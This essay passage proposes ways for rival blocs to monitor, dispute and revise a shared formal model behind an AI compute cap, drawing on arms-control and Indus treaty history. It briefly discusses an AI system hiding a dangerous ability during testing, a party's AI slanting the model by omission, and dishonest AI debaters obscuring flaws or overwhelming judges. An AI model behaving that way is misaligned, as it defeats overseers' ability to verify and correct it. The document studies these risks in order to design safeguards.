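The threshold of 20 is a little stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% may have an actual rate of, say, 3.2%, and shows how to lower the threshold when the exact rate can be calculated. Rivals may still prefer 20 because anyone can check it with a calculator.

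A more serious drawback is that the test is slow. If the true chance is 5%, the evidence takes more than 70 runs on average to reach 20, by which time three or four runs will typically have gone wrong. If the true chance is 2%, twice the agreed maximum, the evidence tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never sound. The blocs can make such misses less likely by running tests against 2%, 5% and 10% side by side and averaging the three totals. The average still satisfies the same inequality.

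### Fixing the rule before the data

Suppose the blocs had agreed only to "monitor the incident rate" and left the details for later. Three incidents arrive in 20 runs. B wants a lower cap, so its experts propose testing against 15%, the rate actually observed, and calculate evidence of about 253. A would lose from the revision, and its experts argue that a small excess is more plausible, test against 1.5%, and get about 3.1. Both alternatives sound reasonable, and the data don't determine which one to use.

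The starting point is just as easy to manipulate. If two incidents come at runs 14 and 18, the evidence stands at about 12 after 20 runs. But B could propose starting the count at run 14, arguing that training methods changed around then, and the evidence would have reached 22 by run 18. Ville's inequality holds only if the blocs choose the alternative and the starting point without seeing the results. A rule they choose afterwards has no known false-alarm rate, even if everyone chooses in good faith.

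Agreeing early is also easier politically, because neither bloc knows yet which errors will turn up. In the compute-cap case, however, A can guess that it has more to lose from a lower cap than B does. The blocs could adopt one false-alarm rate for a hundred monitored assumptions, including some whose failure would hurt B, so that A would find it harder to tell whether a strict rule helps or harms it overall.

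To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across a hundred assumptions, the blocs can allow each one a 0.05% chance, which raises each threshold from 20 to 2,000. In the example, it would then take more than 180 runs on average to detect a true chance of 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes a less strict procedure, e-BH, that limits the expected share of alarms that are false. A coalition could reasonably use e-BH for alarms that only start an investigation and keep the stricter rule for alarms that trigger the backup.

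### The price of a wide credal set

The blocs could avoid most alarms by agreeing on a looser limit at the start. If the model allowed up to a 3% chance of a dangerous result, an incident would multiply the evidence by only 1.67. Three incidents in 20 runs would bring it to about 3.2, far short of 20. If the true chance were 5%, reaching 20 would take more than 500 runs on average.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) covers the general problem of detecting that a model is wrong when the model is a set of distributions. A monitor must keep to its stated false-alarm rate under every process the model allows, and should raise the alarm quickly under any other. Each distribution the parties add to the set is therefore one more explanation that the data have to rule out. However, a single observation refutes the whole set if it is impossible under every distribution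 in it.

Evidence seldom refutes a wide set, but a wide set permits fewer useful policies. Suppose the specification says that the chance of any dangerous result in a year must not exceed 20%. With a 1% limit on the risk per run, the blocs can prove that up to 22 runs a year meet the specification. With a 3% limit, they can prove it for only seven.

This gives each bloc a reason to be careful about what it asks for. A, with its large data centres, would like the 1% limit because it allows more training, but that is also the limit that three incidents can overturn. If A thinks the true figure might be closer to 3%, it has to weigh 15 extra runs a year against a good chance of an alarm. The trade-off exists only if an alarm would leave A worse off, which depends on the backup policy.

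### What existing monitors can check

Several recent papers apply these ideas to single systems, mostly robots and vehicles. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that directly tests part of a system's safety proof. A barrier certificate assigns a number to every state of the system, and the proof relies on a condition about how that number drifts as the system moves. The monitor checks this condition on real trajectories and ends the episode when the evidence against it is strong enough. Engineers can save the trajectory as a counterexample and use it to improve the certificate or policy, but only between episodes. This restriction would suit a coalition because neither bloc could quietly adjust the model during a test. The method is meant for use while the system is still in its safe region, so it has to raise the alarm before an accident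 happens.

Engineers can sometimes test the model before deployment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) considers a verified system that moves to a new environment. Its model gives ranges of probabilities, much like a credal set. The engineers collect fresh trajectories in the new environment and calculate the probability that the real behaviour still falls within those ranges. This probability is Bayesian, so it depends partly on their prior beliefs, which rival blocs may not share. An e-value also requires choosing an alternative to test against, but its false-alarm limit holds even for someone who finds that alternative implausible.

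World models that a neural network learns from data are harder to monitor. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), the most rigorous guarantee for one so far covers only the structure the model acquires in training. It doesn't limit how wrong any particular prediction may be in use, and it assumes very simple random noise. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that learned models predict well but often leave the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety limits outside the model. A monitor needs these because it can only test claims that somebody has written down. In this respect, a formal model that rivals negotiate line by line would be easier to monitor than most of what the industry now calls a world model.

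Another practical difficulty is that deciding whether each run was dangerous takes a lot of work. *CENTRY* (2026) reviews a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines a few verified labels with many machine-generated ones and still limits false alarms. The blocs could inspect a sample of runs thoroughly and rely on automatic tests for the rest. *CENTRY* also finds that none of the monitors it reviews adjusts the system it monitors. This gap matters less for a coalition, since the parties would want to approve any adjustment themselves.

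### Errors the monitor can't see

Some errors concern events too rare for counting to reveal them quickly. Suppose blackouts on the grid are ten times as frequent as the agreed limit of 5 in 10,000 a month. Even a test against the correct alternative would need more than 35 years on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. This is the practical reason to monitor the proof's premises instead of its conclusion. If the true chance of a cold snap were 30%, counting cold snaps would reveal the error in three or four years. A wrong assumption about line temperatures should show up much sooner, because sensors can read them every minute.

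A concept missing from the model may never show up in the monitoring data. The monitor has to record the pool of home batteries from the earlier example as either a power station or a group of customers, and total supply and demand can look normal under both labels. No alarm goes off then, even though it is now unclear what the specification means. Similarly, if a newly trained AI system conceals a dangerous ability during testing, the blocs record that the test found no problems, and the evidence against the model falls by 4%.

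*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as growing uncertainty or a safety filter that intervenes more and more often, even when no single event counts as a failure. This might catch some missing mechanisms but is less likely to catch missing concepts, because somebody still has to choose which signs to record. The monitor can also fail because of stale data, a badly chosen threshold, a lost connection or so many alerts that people stop reading them. Zou warns that the monitor, the simulator and the safety case may use different interpretations of uncertainty or acceptable risk. If the blocs revise the model without updating the monitor, the monitor will keep testing the old model.

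### Who gains from an alarm

The backup policy affects how the benefits are divided between the parties, although the proposals present it as an engineering choice. In the compute-cap case, the obvious backup is the lower cap. Once the alarm sounds, B has what it wanted from the revision, and A can no longer demand anything in return for its consent, because refusing leaves the lower cap in place. If the backup instead bans all large training runs, A badly wants to replace the ban with the revised cap, and B can demand something in return for agreeing. So whoever designs the backup also sets the disagreement point for the negotiations that follow an alarm.

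When the blocs sign the agreement, they could have the bargaining solver choose the backup policy too. That would be fairer than leaving the choice to engineers, but it might not produce an even split. A backup has to be safe under weaker assumptions, so the solver has fewer policies to choose from, and all of them may restrict A more than B. In that case, the blocs could compensate A with a fixed payment if they switch to the backup. The backup also must not depend on the same assumption as the main policy. For example, a slightly lower cap that is safe only if the 1% figure holds would be no use after an alarm about that figure.

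A backup that favours B also gives B a reason to set off the alarm. Three incidents in the first 47 runs are enough, even if the model is accurate, and B could cause them by deliberately training a few systems recklessly or tampering with the test equipment. Ville's inequality doesn't protect against this, because it limits only the false alarms that arise by chance when the data follow the model, and the model presumably doesn't include sabotage. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends assuming that adversaries will attack an AI system's picture of its surroundings by manipulating sensors or poisoning data, and in a coalition the adversary may be one of the signatories.

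One remedy is to count only A's runs when deciding on a switch that benefits B. The test remains valid as long as the blocs agree on this in advance, but it takes longer because there are fewer runs. A would then control all the data, however, and would prefer that there be no alarm. If it hid two of the three incidents in the example, the evidence after 20 runs would be about 2.3 instead of 62. A better remedy is a backup that leaves both blocs somewhat worse off than normal operation, so that neither wants a false alarm. A may still want to suppress a true alarm if it expects to lose from the revision that follows. Although the threshold and the alternative are already fixed, a bloc that dislikes the result can still dispute whether the recorded incidents are genuine.

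## Settling disputes over evidence

Suppose three of the first 20 training runs have a dangerous result and the alarm sounds. A, which would lose from a lower cap, can object on several grounds, and each objection needs a different kind of judge.

A may say that the data are not genuine, suspecting that B deliberately trained one of the three systems recklessly or that somebody tampered with the tests. Even one disputed record matters, because two incidents would not have set off the alarm. Settling the dispute takes an auditor who can examine logs and equipment and question the people who handled them.

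A may instead accept all three incidents but dispute what they imply for the model. If all three systems used the same new training method, A's experts will want to add a rule about that method and keep the 1% limit for everything else. B's experts think the limit itself is wrong. The incidents fit both views, so the blocs need a specialist's judgment or another experiment.

The dispute may also be about what the agreement means. Suppose one of the systems could plan a cyberattack but needed a person to carry out one step. More testing won't show whether it had the ability that the blocs agreed to prevent, because that depends on what they meant by the words they signed. A lawyer or the blocs themselves should decide.

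The Open Agency Architecture doesn't specify a body to settle any of these disputes. In davidad's post, the version-control system records which stakeholders have reviewed each part of the model, where they defer to each other and "where they agree to disagree". The later vote is on whether to deploy a policy, and a majority can approve deployment without deciding whose account of the data is right.

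If the blocs leave a dispute unsettled and use a credal set that holds both views, the result always favors the more pessimistic party. Suppose A puts the chance of a dangerous result at 1% per run and B puts it at 5%. A set that covers both has to extend to 5%. Under the earlier limit of a 20% chance per year, the blocs can then prove only four runs a year acceptable, compared with 22 under A's estimate. They would also get four if they adopted B's view outright.

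### Who could decide

The blocs could use any of these procedures, or several in sequence.

| Procedure | Who decides | What binds the parties | Main cost | How a party can game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint technical committee | Experts from both blocs | Only what both sides accept | Little money, but possibly no answer | Tell its experts never to concede |
| Neutral expert | A specialist whom an outside body appoints | The expert's finding, if the agreement says so | Months or years | Obstruct the appointment, or deny that the question is technical |
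| Arbitration | A panel of lawyers and engineers | An award, usually without appeal | Years | Refuse to take part and carry on as before |
| Joint experiment | The result, read by a rule fixed beforehand | That rule | The experiment itself, and access to secret sites | Insist on a method that suits its wider aims |
| Debate between AI systems | A human or AI judge | Nothing, unless the agreement says so | Computing power and disclosure of evidence | Flood the judge with claims, or hide a flaw among many steps |

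A joint committee is the natural place to start because most errors are probably honest mistakes, which experts who share data can often find within days. However, the committee cannot settle a dispute when its experts split by bloc.

A joint experiment avoids that deadlock if the blocs agree beforehand how to interpret the results. For the dispute over the new training method, they could train 20 systems by the old method in a shared laboratory and agree that any dangerous result means a lower cap. They would still have an 18% chance of seeing at least one such result if the 1% limit is right, and a 36% chance of seeing none if the true chance is 5%. Even with 20 of the largest permitted training runs, the experiment would often lead to the wrong conclusion, so the blocs would have to decide in advance which mistake they would rather risk.

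### Measuring Soviet explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade on a dispute like this. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the most detailed account, reports that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, although both countries said they had kept to the limit since 1976.

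Each side planned to check the other from a distance, using seismic waves. Seismologists average the strength of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude M, and then find the yield q from

M = A + B log q + bias correction.

American scientists had derived A and B from explosions of known size, mainly in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there and looks too big without the correction. The United States had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

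In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. The centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that the formula needed a correction. But it did not want to risk underestimating Soviet tests, so it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested.

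Applying only half the correction still leaves a large error. Suppose a test of 150 kilotons looks like 300 with no correction. Because magnitude is logarithmic, half the correction divides the estimate by √2, or about 1.4, so the test still looks like 212. A deliberately cautious estimate like this can be a sensible reason to investigate, but from 1981 until 1990 the American government used it to tell Congress repeatedly that the Soviet Union had committed "likely" violations.

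Officials also misread the uncertainty. Experts described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 might, "with 95 percent probability", really be as large as 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring 600 or above. Tests at exactly 150 would measure above the limit half the time, so a few high readings were not evidence of cheating. With the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from a country that obeyed the treaty.

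Critics of the treaty thought the correction was political. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and so made tests of around 300 kilotons count as legal. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had placed its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site and later sued the American government for test data. But van der Vink and Paine had the better case on the physics. The Alaskan explosion had already shown that the bias was real, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise concluded that ignoring the differences between the sites had led to false claims of cheating.

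The treaty already contained a remedy. Each country was to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct test area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted the measurements. The two countries therefore went more than 12 years without the data that could have removed those doubts. To avoid this, a coalition should exchange its calibration data when its members sign the agreement.

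President Reagan wanted a different method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. Reagan's administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3, but this depended on placing the cable carefully, since misjudging the distance by a metre shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as good.

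CORRTEX also needs the cooperation of the country that is testing, so it can't detect secret tests and would be useless for policing a complete ban. A senior Pentagon official wrote soon after leaving office that some people in government considered this an advantage, because working on CORRTEX left less time for working on a ban.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure one of their own explosions with CORRTEX. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. The discrepancy doesn't imply that anyone cheated, since 163 is less than 20 percent above 140. But the Americans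 now wanted an allowance for measurement error that they had refused to give Soviet tests.

The Soviet half of the experiment followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used calibration curves from earlier work to calculate the test's yield from seismic waves as 113 kilotons. Because the curves already existed, nobody could accuse them of choosing curves to fit the result. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded four of them, and its measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

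This evidence settled most of the technical question, and the accusations faded. In its annual report to Congress in February 1990, the American government said only that "past evidence suggested" violations, and the Senate consented to ratification that September without a dissenting vote. The Cold War was also ending, so the experiment deserves only part of the credit. The American government refused to release the yields that Moscow had handed over, although Moscow had reportedly agreed to publication, so outside scientists could not use them to check the old accusations.

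Van der Vink and Paine blame the dispute on a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the United States could verify a test ban also wanted to keep testing. If this is right, better seismology alone would not have ended the dispute. A similar conflict could arise in the compute-cap case, where A's main authority on dangerous training runs might well be the agency that pays for A's data centres.

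### The Indus and the choice of forum

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank brokered, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and gives Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if their design meets detailed limits, such as how much water a plant can hold back. Disputes can go to a neutral expert, who is an engineer, or to a Court of Arbitration, which has both lawyers and engineers. Since 2016 the two countries have disagreed about whether the expert or the court should judge two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle.

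Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration in August 2016. Six weeks later India asked for a neutral expert to answer questions that the Permanent Court of Arbitration calls essentially identical in *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025). The World Bank, whose role in appointing them is largely clerical, had no clear power to choose between the requests. It paused both in December 2016 and let both resume in 2022, so the neutral expert, an engineer named Michel Lino, and a five-member court had overlapping cases.

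India argues that technical disputes must go to the neutral expert first, and it has boycotted the court. Under the treaty, a court decides questions about its own competence, and in July 2023 this court unanimously found that it could hear Pakistan's case. India was not persuaded, because it thinks the court should not exist and so has no reason to accept the court's ruling on its own competence.

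In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and said it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". In June the court ruled that a party can't stop a case by a decision it makes after the case has begun. It added that the same would apply to the neutral expert's proceedings, which India had requested.

The court then ruled on the design questions. In August 2025 it held that India's plants must strictly comply with the treaty even where engineering "best practice" might favour something else, as *Hague court orders India to ‘let flow’ Western River waters for Pakistan* reported. This makes it harder for experts to settle such disputes, because a better-engineered design can still breach the treaty. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan wins key Procedural Ruling against India* (2026) describes a further award in May 2026 on the maximum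 amount of water a plant may hold back. India rejected that award too.

In the biggest ruling, on 31 August 2026, the court found unanimously that the treaty remains fully in force. According to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*, the court held that the terrorism allegations would not be a material breach even if they were true, because the treaty doesn't deal with terrorism. It also rejected arguments based on population growth, climate change and advances in dam technology. This matters to a coalition, since it means a party can't leave merely because the world no longer matches what the negotiators assumed.

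The court also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at Ratle until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. Latif (2026), in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, reports that this decision should come in July 2027, almost 11 years after Pakistan's first request. The restriction makes sense because a finished dam is hard to lower. This time the two forums also work together, since the court's order keeps the expert's decision from coming too late to affect the dam.

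India's foreign ministry responded that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects. India had already begun work in 2025 to enlarge the reservoirs of two plants in Kashmir, according to Khaleej Times (*India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says*, 2026). On 10 October 2026, Business Standard's *The river in between* described India's terms as "unchanged".

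The treaty gave nobody outside the dispute the power to decide which forum should go first, and this caused years of the delay. A coalition could give that decision to someone who will hear neither case, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and name a default forum in case the deadline passes. It could also send every dispute to one panel of engineers and lawyers, so the classification would matter less.

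The agreement also has to specify what happens during a dispute. If the old cap stays in force, A gains from every month of argument about the forum, but if the alarm has already brought in a lower cap, B gains from the delay. None of this would compel a party willing to walk away, as India's response shows.

### AI systems arguing before a judge

Both cases took years, but rulings about AI may have to come within weeks. One faster option is to let two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. Researchers have studied this kind of debate since 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI on questions they find too hard to answer directly. Ideally, the debaters narrow a large disagreement to one small fact. In a dispute about a long computer program, for example, they might end up arguing about which version of a library the program uses, which the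 judge can look up.

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is the most relevant to rival blocs because its judges began with opposed beliefs. The experimenters recruited people online with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. The correlation between their final judgments and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. Debate also led fewer people to abandon correct beliefs than consultancy did, and consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Debate clearly helped, though a correlation of 0.41 still leaves many wrong verdicts.

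AI judges have done worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts were no more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate made the judge more accurate when its initial belief was correct and less accurate when that belief was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The judge's confidence fell by 1.4 to 6.5 points in every condition, including those in which accuracy improved, so it was not a reliable guide either. If AI judges generally lean further towards what they already believe, the choice of judge strongly affects the verdict.

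*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to weak AI judges, but it also reviews earlier evidence that they tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output. This last bias is a particular problem for a coalition, because a judge running on A's model might favour a debater running on the same model. For now, the evidence supports using human judges for anything important, and perhaps AI judges for minor disagreements.

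### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can also exploit the way debate breaks an argument into parts. Suppose A claims that the old cap is safe because systems trained just below it have none of 100 dangerous abilities. A's argument has one statement per ability, and one of the 100 is false, but neither side can tell which. In the original form of debate, B must pick one statement to challenge, and 99 times in 100 it picks a true one and loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose unplanned in early experiments with human debaters.

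Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover, here A's system, breaks its claim into smaller statements.
2. The estimator, B's system, gives each statement a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a statement whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
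4. The debate continues on that statement in the same way, until it reaches something that a person can judge.

In the example, B might give each statement a 97% chance of being true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 5%, so A's claim fails unless A can show that B's probabilities are wrong, which A can't do because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

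Some true claims fail too. Suppose all 100 statements are true. At 97% each, the overall chance is still only about 5%, but at 99.9% each it would be about 90%. The verdict depends on differences of less than three percentage points per statement, which no judge can assess reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable. Their protocol can't tell a true unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable.

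These results are theoretical. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the current text dates from July 2026. Even if the theorem holds up, a coalition has to decide which side has the burden of proof. When an argument is too delicate to judge, the cap is lowered if A had to prove the old cap safe, but stays the same if B had to prove it dangerous. Safety arguments often consist of long lists of things that won't go wrong, so this choice could decide many cases.

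The estimator also needs about as much computing power as the prover. In the compute-cap case, A has the larger data centres, so the blocs might have to run both debaters on shared machines with equal computing budgets.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because A may have good evidence that its training methods are safe but not want B to see those methods. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a statement is true without revealing why, and a debate that did the same would be useful to rivals. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result to debate, showing that when the honest opponent has realistic computing power, no general method lets the prover win while keeping its evidence hidden. Special methods may still work for particular claims. Otherwise A has to choose between revealing its evidence and losing the argument, unless both blocs trust a sealed facility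 to hold the debate.

### Persuasive AI and the judge

Debate also relies on judges responding to good arguments more than to skilful ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations in total. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could earn cash bonuses.

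The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, AI still led by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

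AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied, so listeners mostly couldn't tell when they were being given false claims.

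These results make it risky to let one party's AI system brief a judge in private. A neutral expert who spends a week asking A's system about A's data centres is in much the same position as the listeners. Better knowledge of the issue protected listeners only slightly, and AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed ones. The results don't show that debate fails, because each listener heard from one persuader with no opponent to correct it, which is closer to consultancy, and the listeners were survey participants judging policies rather than specialists judging facts.

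The experiments also suggest rules for debates. The blocs could limit both sides to the same small number of words and claims, and require each claim to have a source that the judge's staff can check. The limit on length removed AI's advantage over people, although nobody has shown that it makes verdicts more accurate. Waiting also helps, since the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but few disputes about a live training programme could wait that long.

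### When a party's AI wrote the model

davidad compares people's review of the largely AI-written world model to code review at Google, where at least three people have read each of several billion lines. But Google's reviewers all work for one company and want the code to work. Reviewers from rival blocs can't assume that the author of a passage shares their aims.

Suppose A's AI system writes the part of the model that covers large training runs, because A has the most data about them. The system can favour A without stating anything false. For example, if A's training methods are the risky ones, it might describe risk as depending on total computing power and leave out the training method. B's reviewers might not notice the omission, because the equations would fit the data A supplied. When an incident later casts doubt on this part of the model, the system that wrote it will also be the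 best-informed source on it, and it can produce explanations faster than anyone can check them.

davidad warned that reading an AI assistant's output can't substitute for understanding the formal model, because such outputs are often untruthful. That was about honest mistakes in 2022. The warning applies with more force to a system that one side has trained to win arguments, especially if people can no longer follow the model without help.

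B's best protection is probably to use its own AI system as a reviewer. This works less well if both blocs rent their systems from the same developer, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that companies that build persuasive AI could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their systems argue for. A bloc that depends on its rival's AI industry would have particular reason to worry.

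The coalition could also require an AI system to state, each time it adds a passage, what observations would show the passage to be wrong. The blocs would store this statement before any dispute arises, and the judge in a dispute would start from it instead of a new explanation written to defend the passage. The blocs could also assign each passage to the side that would lose if the passage were biased in the other's favour. For example, B's system would use A's data to draft the rules on large training runs. B's system would then have its own reasons to exaggerate the risk, but A knows the subject best and is well placed to catch any exaggeration.

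## Editing the model and redoing the proofs

Once the blocs have agreed on what went wrong, somebody has to correct the model. Suppose they agree that it lacks the concept of improving an AI system after training. The model treats a system's abilities as fixed when its training run ends, but developers have found cheap ways to improve a finished system, such as extra training on narrow tasks. The procedure for adding this concept comes from the proposals, and the numbers are invented, as before.

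### One edit, step by step

1. An expert or an AI modelling assistant proposes a patch, which is a small change to the model.
2. Each bloc reviews the patch, and the version-control system records the result.
3. The system merges the patch with other edits that the blocs have accepted in the meantime.
4. The blocs rebase every specification that depends on the changed part of the model.
5. A checker tests the existing certificates, and AI systems search for new proofs where the old ones fail.
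6. The bargaining solver runs again on the corrected model.

Kolly and Segerie propose building complex models from small patches, each of which one expert in the relevant field can fully understand. The blocs could split their edit into three:

- a new quantity, the computing power that developers spend on a system after its training run
- an equation linking this quantity to the system's abilities
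- a range for its effect, such as that one unit of later improvement adds as much ability as two to five units of ordinary training

A's experts can then accept the quantity and the equation while disputing the range. The version-control system would record their verdict on each patch, along with the discussion. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, AI assistants would also join these discussions, with people or possibly with each other.

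### Merging edits to a model

Programmers already use version control to combine edits by many people. But the usual tool, git, can merge only plain text files, as *Universal Version Control* from the software research lab Ink & Switch points out. Git compares lines of text and generally reports a conflict only when two people have changed the same part of a file.

Suppose the agreed chance of a cold snap is between 5% and 15%, and the two ends of this range are stored in different parts of a file. One engineer raises the lower end to 10%. Another, who has different data, cuts the upper end to 8%. Either edit alone gives a sensible range. Git merges both without reporting a conflict, so the chance now has to be at least 10% and at most 8%, which leaves the credal set empty. A certificate has to hold for every distribution in the set, so when the set is empty, every policy passes, including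 unsafe ones.

Text comparison also reports differences that don't matter. *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* (Lynch, 2023) notes that people can often rearrange the parts of a scientific model without changing its meaning.

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann wants to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. The two ends of the range would then belong to one object, and a conflict report would name the violated constraint, here the rule that the lower end can't exceed the upper end. This catches only violations of constraints that somebody has written down, so two edits can satisfy every written constraint and still be wrong together.

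Ammann also wants a database that can require a proof before it accepts an entry. Anything it stored as a theorem would then be true, as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound. It seems better for a coalition to require only a proof of internal consistency for an edit to the model, and to require a safety proof for deploying a policy. An edit that breaks a certificate would then go into the model and trigger the backup policy. If every edit instead needed a proof that all deployed policies remain safe, the database would reject the most important corrections. For example, raising the maximum chance of a dangerous result from 1% to 5% per run breaks the proof that 22 runs a year are acceptable, so nobody could record the higher figure until somebody had found a safe replacement policy, which A would have little reason to help find.

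In Ammann's design, each AI agent works on its own copy of the database, and the copies synchronise later. This should suit rivals, because a bloc with its own copy can notice if the other bloc alters the shared history. But the copies will sometimes differ, so the agreement has to specify which version is in force.

### What exists so far

Most of this is still a plan. The Topos Institute, which turns new mathematics into modelling software, wrote in *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) that people would need version control to collaborate on models. Its tool, CatColab, lets several people edit a formal model at the same time. *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described CatColab as early alpha. *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes a newer release that can combine small models into larger ones, undo changes and show a time-stamped history. These features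 would help people review a patch, but the announcement doesn't list branching, merging of competing edits or a way to require a proof. Version 0.6 was still the latest release on the institute's blog in November 2026.

Automerge, a tool that Ink & Switch uses, can clone a document and later combine the edits to each copy. Ammann's thesis lists Automerge among the works to build on. However, the combined document may not make sense as a model.

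In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the programme's backend and user interfaces. The backend is supposed to include distributed version control, permissions, and checkers for several kinds of proof. ARIA planned to decide after 12 months whether to continue, judging the backend teams on how well they had defined the requirements, not on working software. In May 2026, Ammann reported that this part of the programme was fully funded but still described the database features as goals. ARIA's programme page in August 2026 listed 22 theory projects but no backend projects, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the software has got.

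### Rebasing the cap

Step 4 looks like clerical work, but it can decide who benefits. Suppose the cap is 100 units of computing power and the specification forbids "training runs above the cap". After the model gains the concept of later improvement, the blocs could rewrite this in at least two ways:

- **Training limit:** the initial training run may use at most 100 units.
- **Total limit:** the initial run and all later improvement may together use at most 100 units.

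| System | Initial run | Later improvement | Training limit | Total limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past system | 95 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Past violation | 110 | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A's next system | 95 | 20 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| B's next system | 60 | 15 | Allowed | Allowed |

The two versions give the same result for every past system, because nobody had spent anything on later improvement, but different results for A's next system. Under the total limit, A must shrink its initial run to 80 units to leave room for the improvement, which has much the same effect as lowering the cap. If A loses 5 and B gains 20, as in the compute-cap case, the choice of wording matters as much as the revision the blocs expected to bargain over. A could then demand the same payment of 12.5 for accepting the total limit.

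Both blocs can claim to preserve the agreement's original meaning. A can argue that the cap was always about training runs, which inspectors can detect in large data centres, and B can argue that its purpose was to prevent dangerous systems. Either bloc may be sincere, and they may have been able to sign only because nobody had to choose between these readings.

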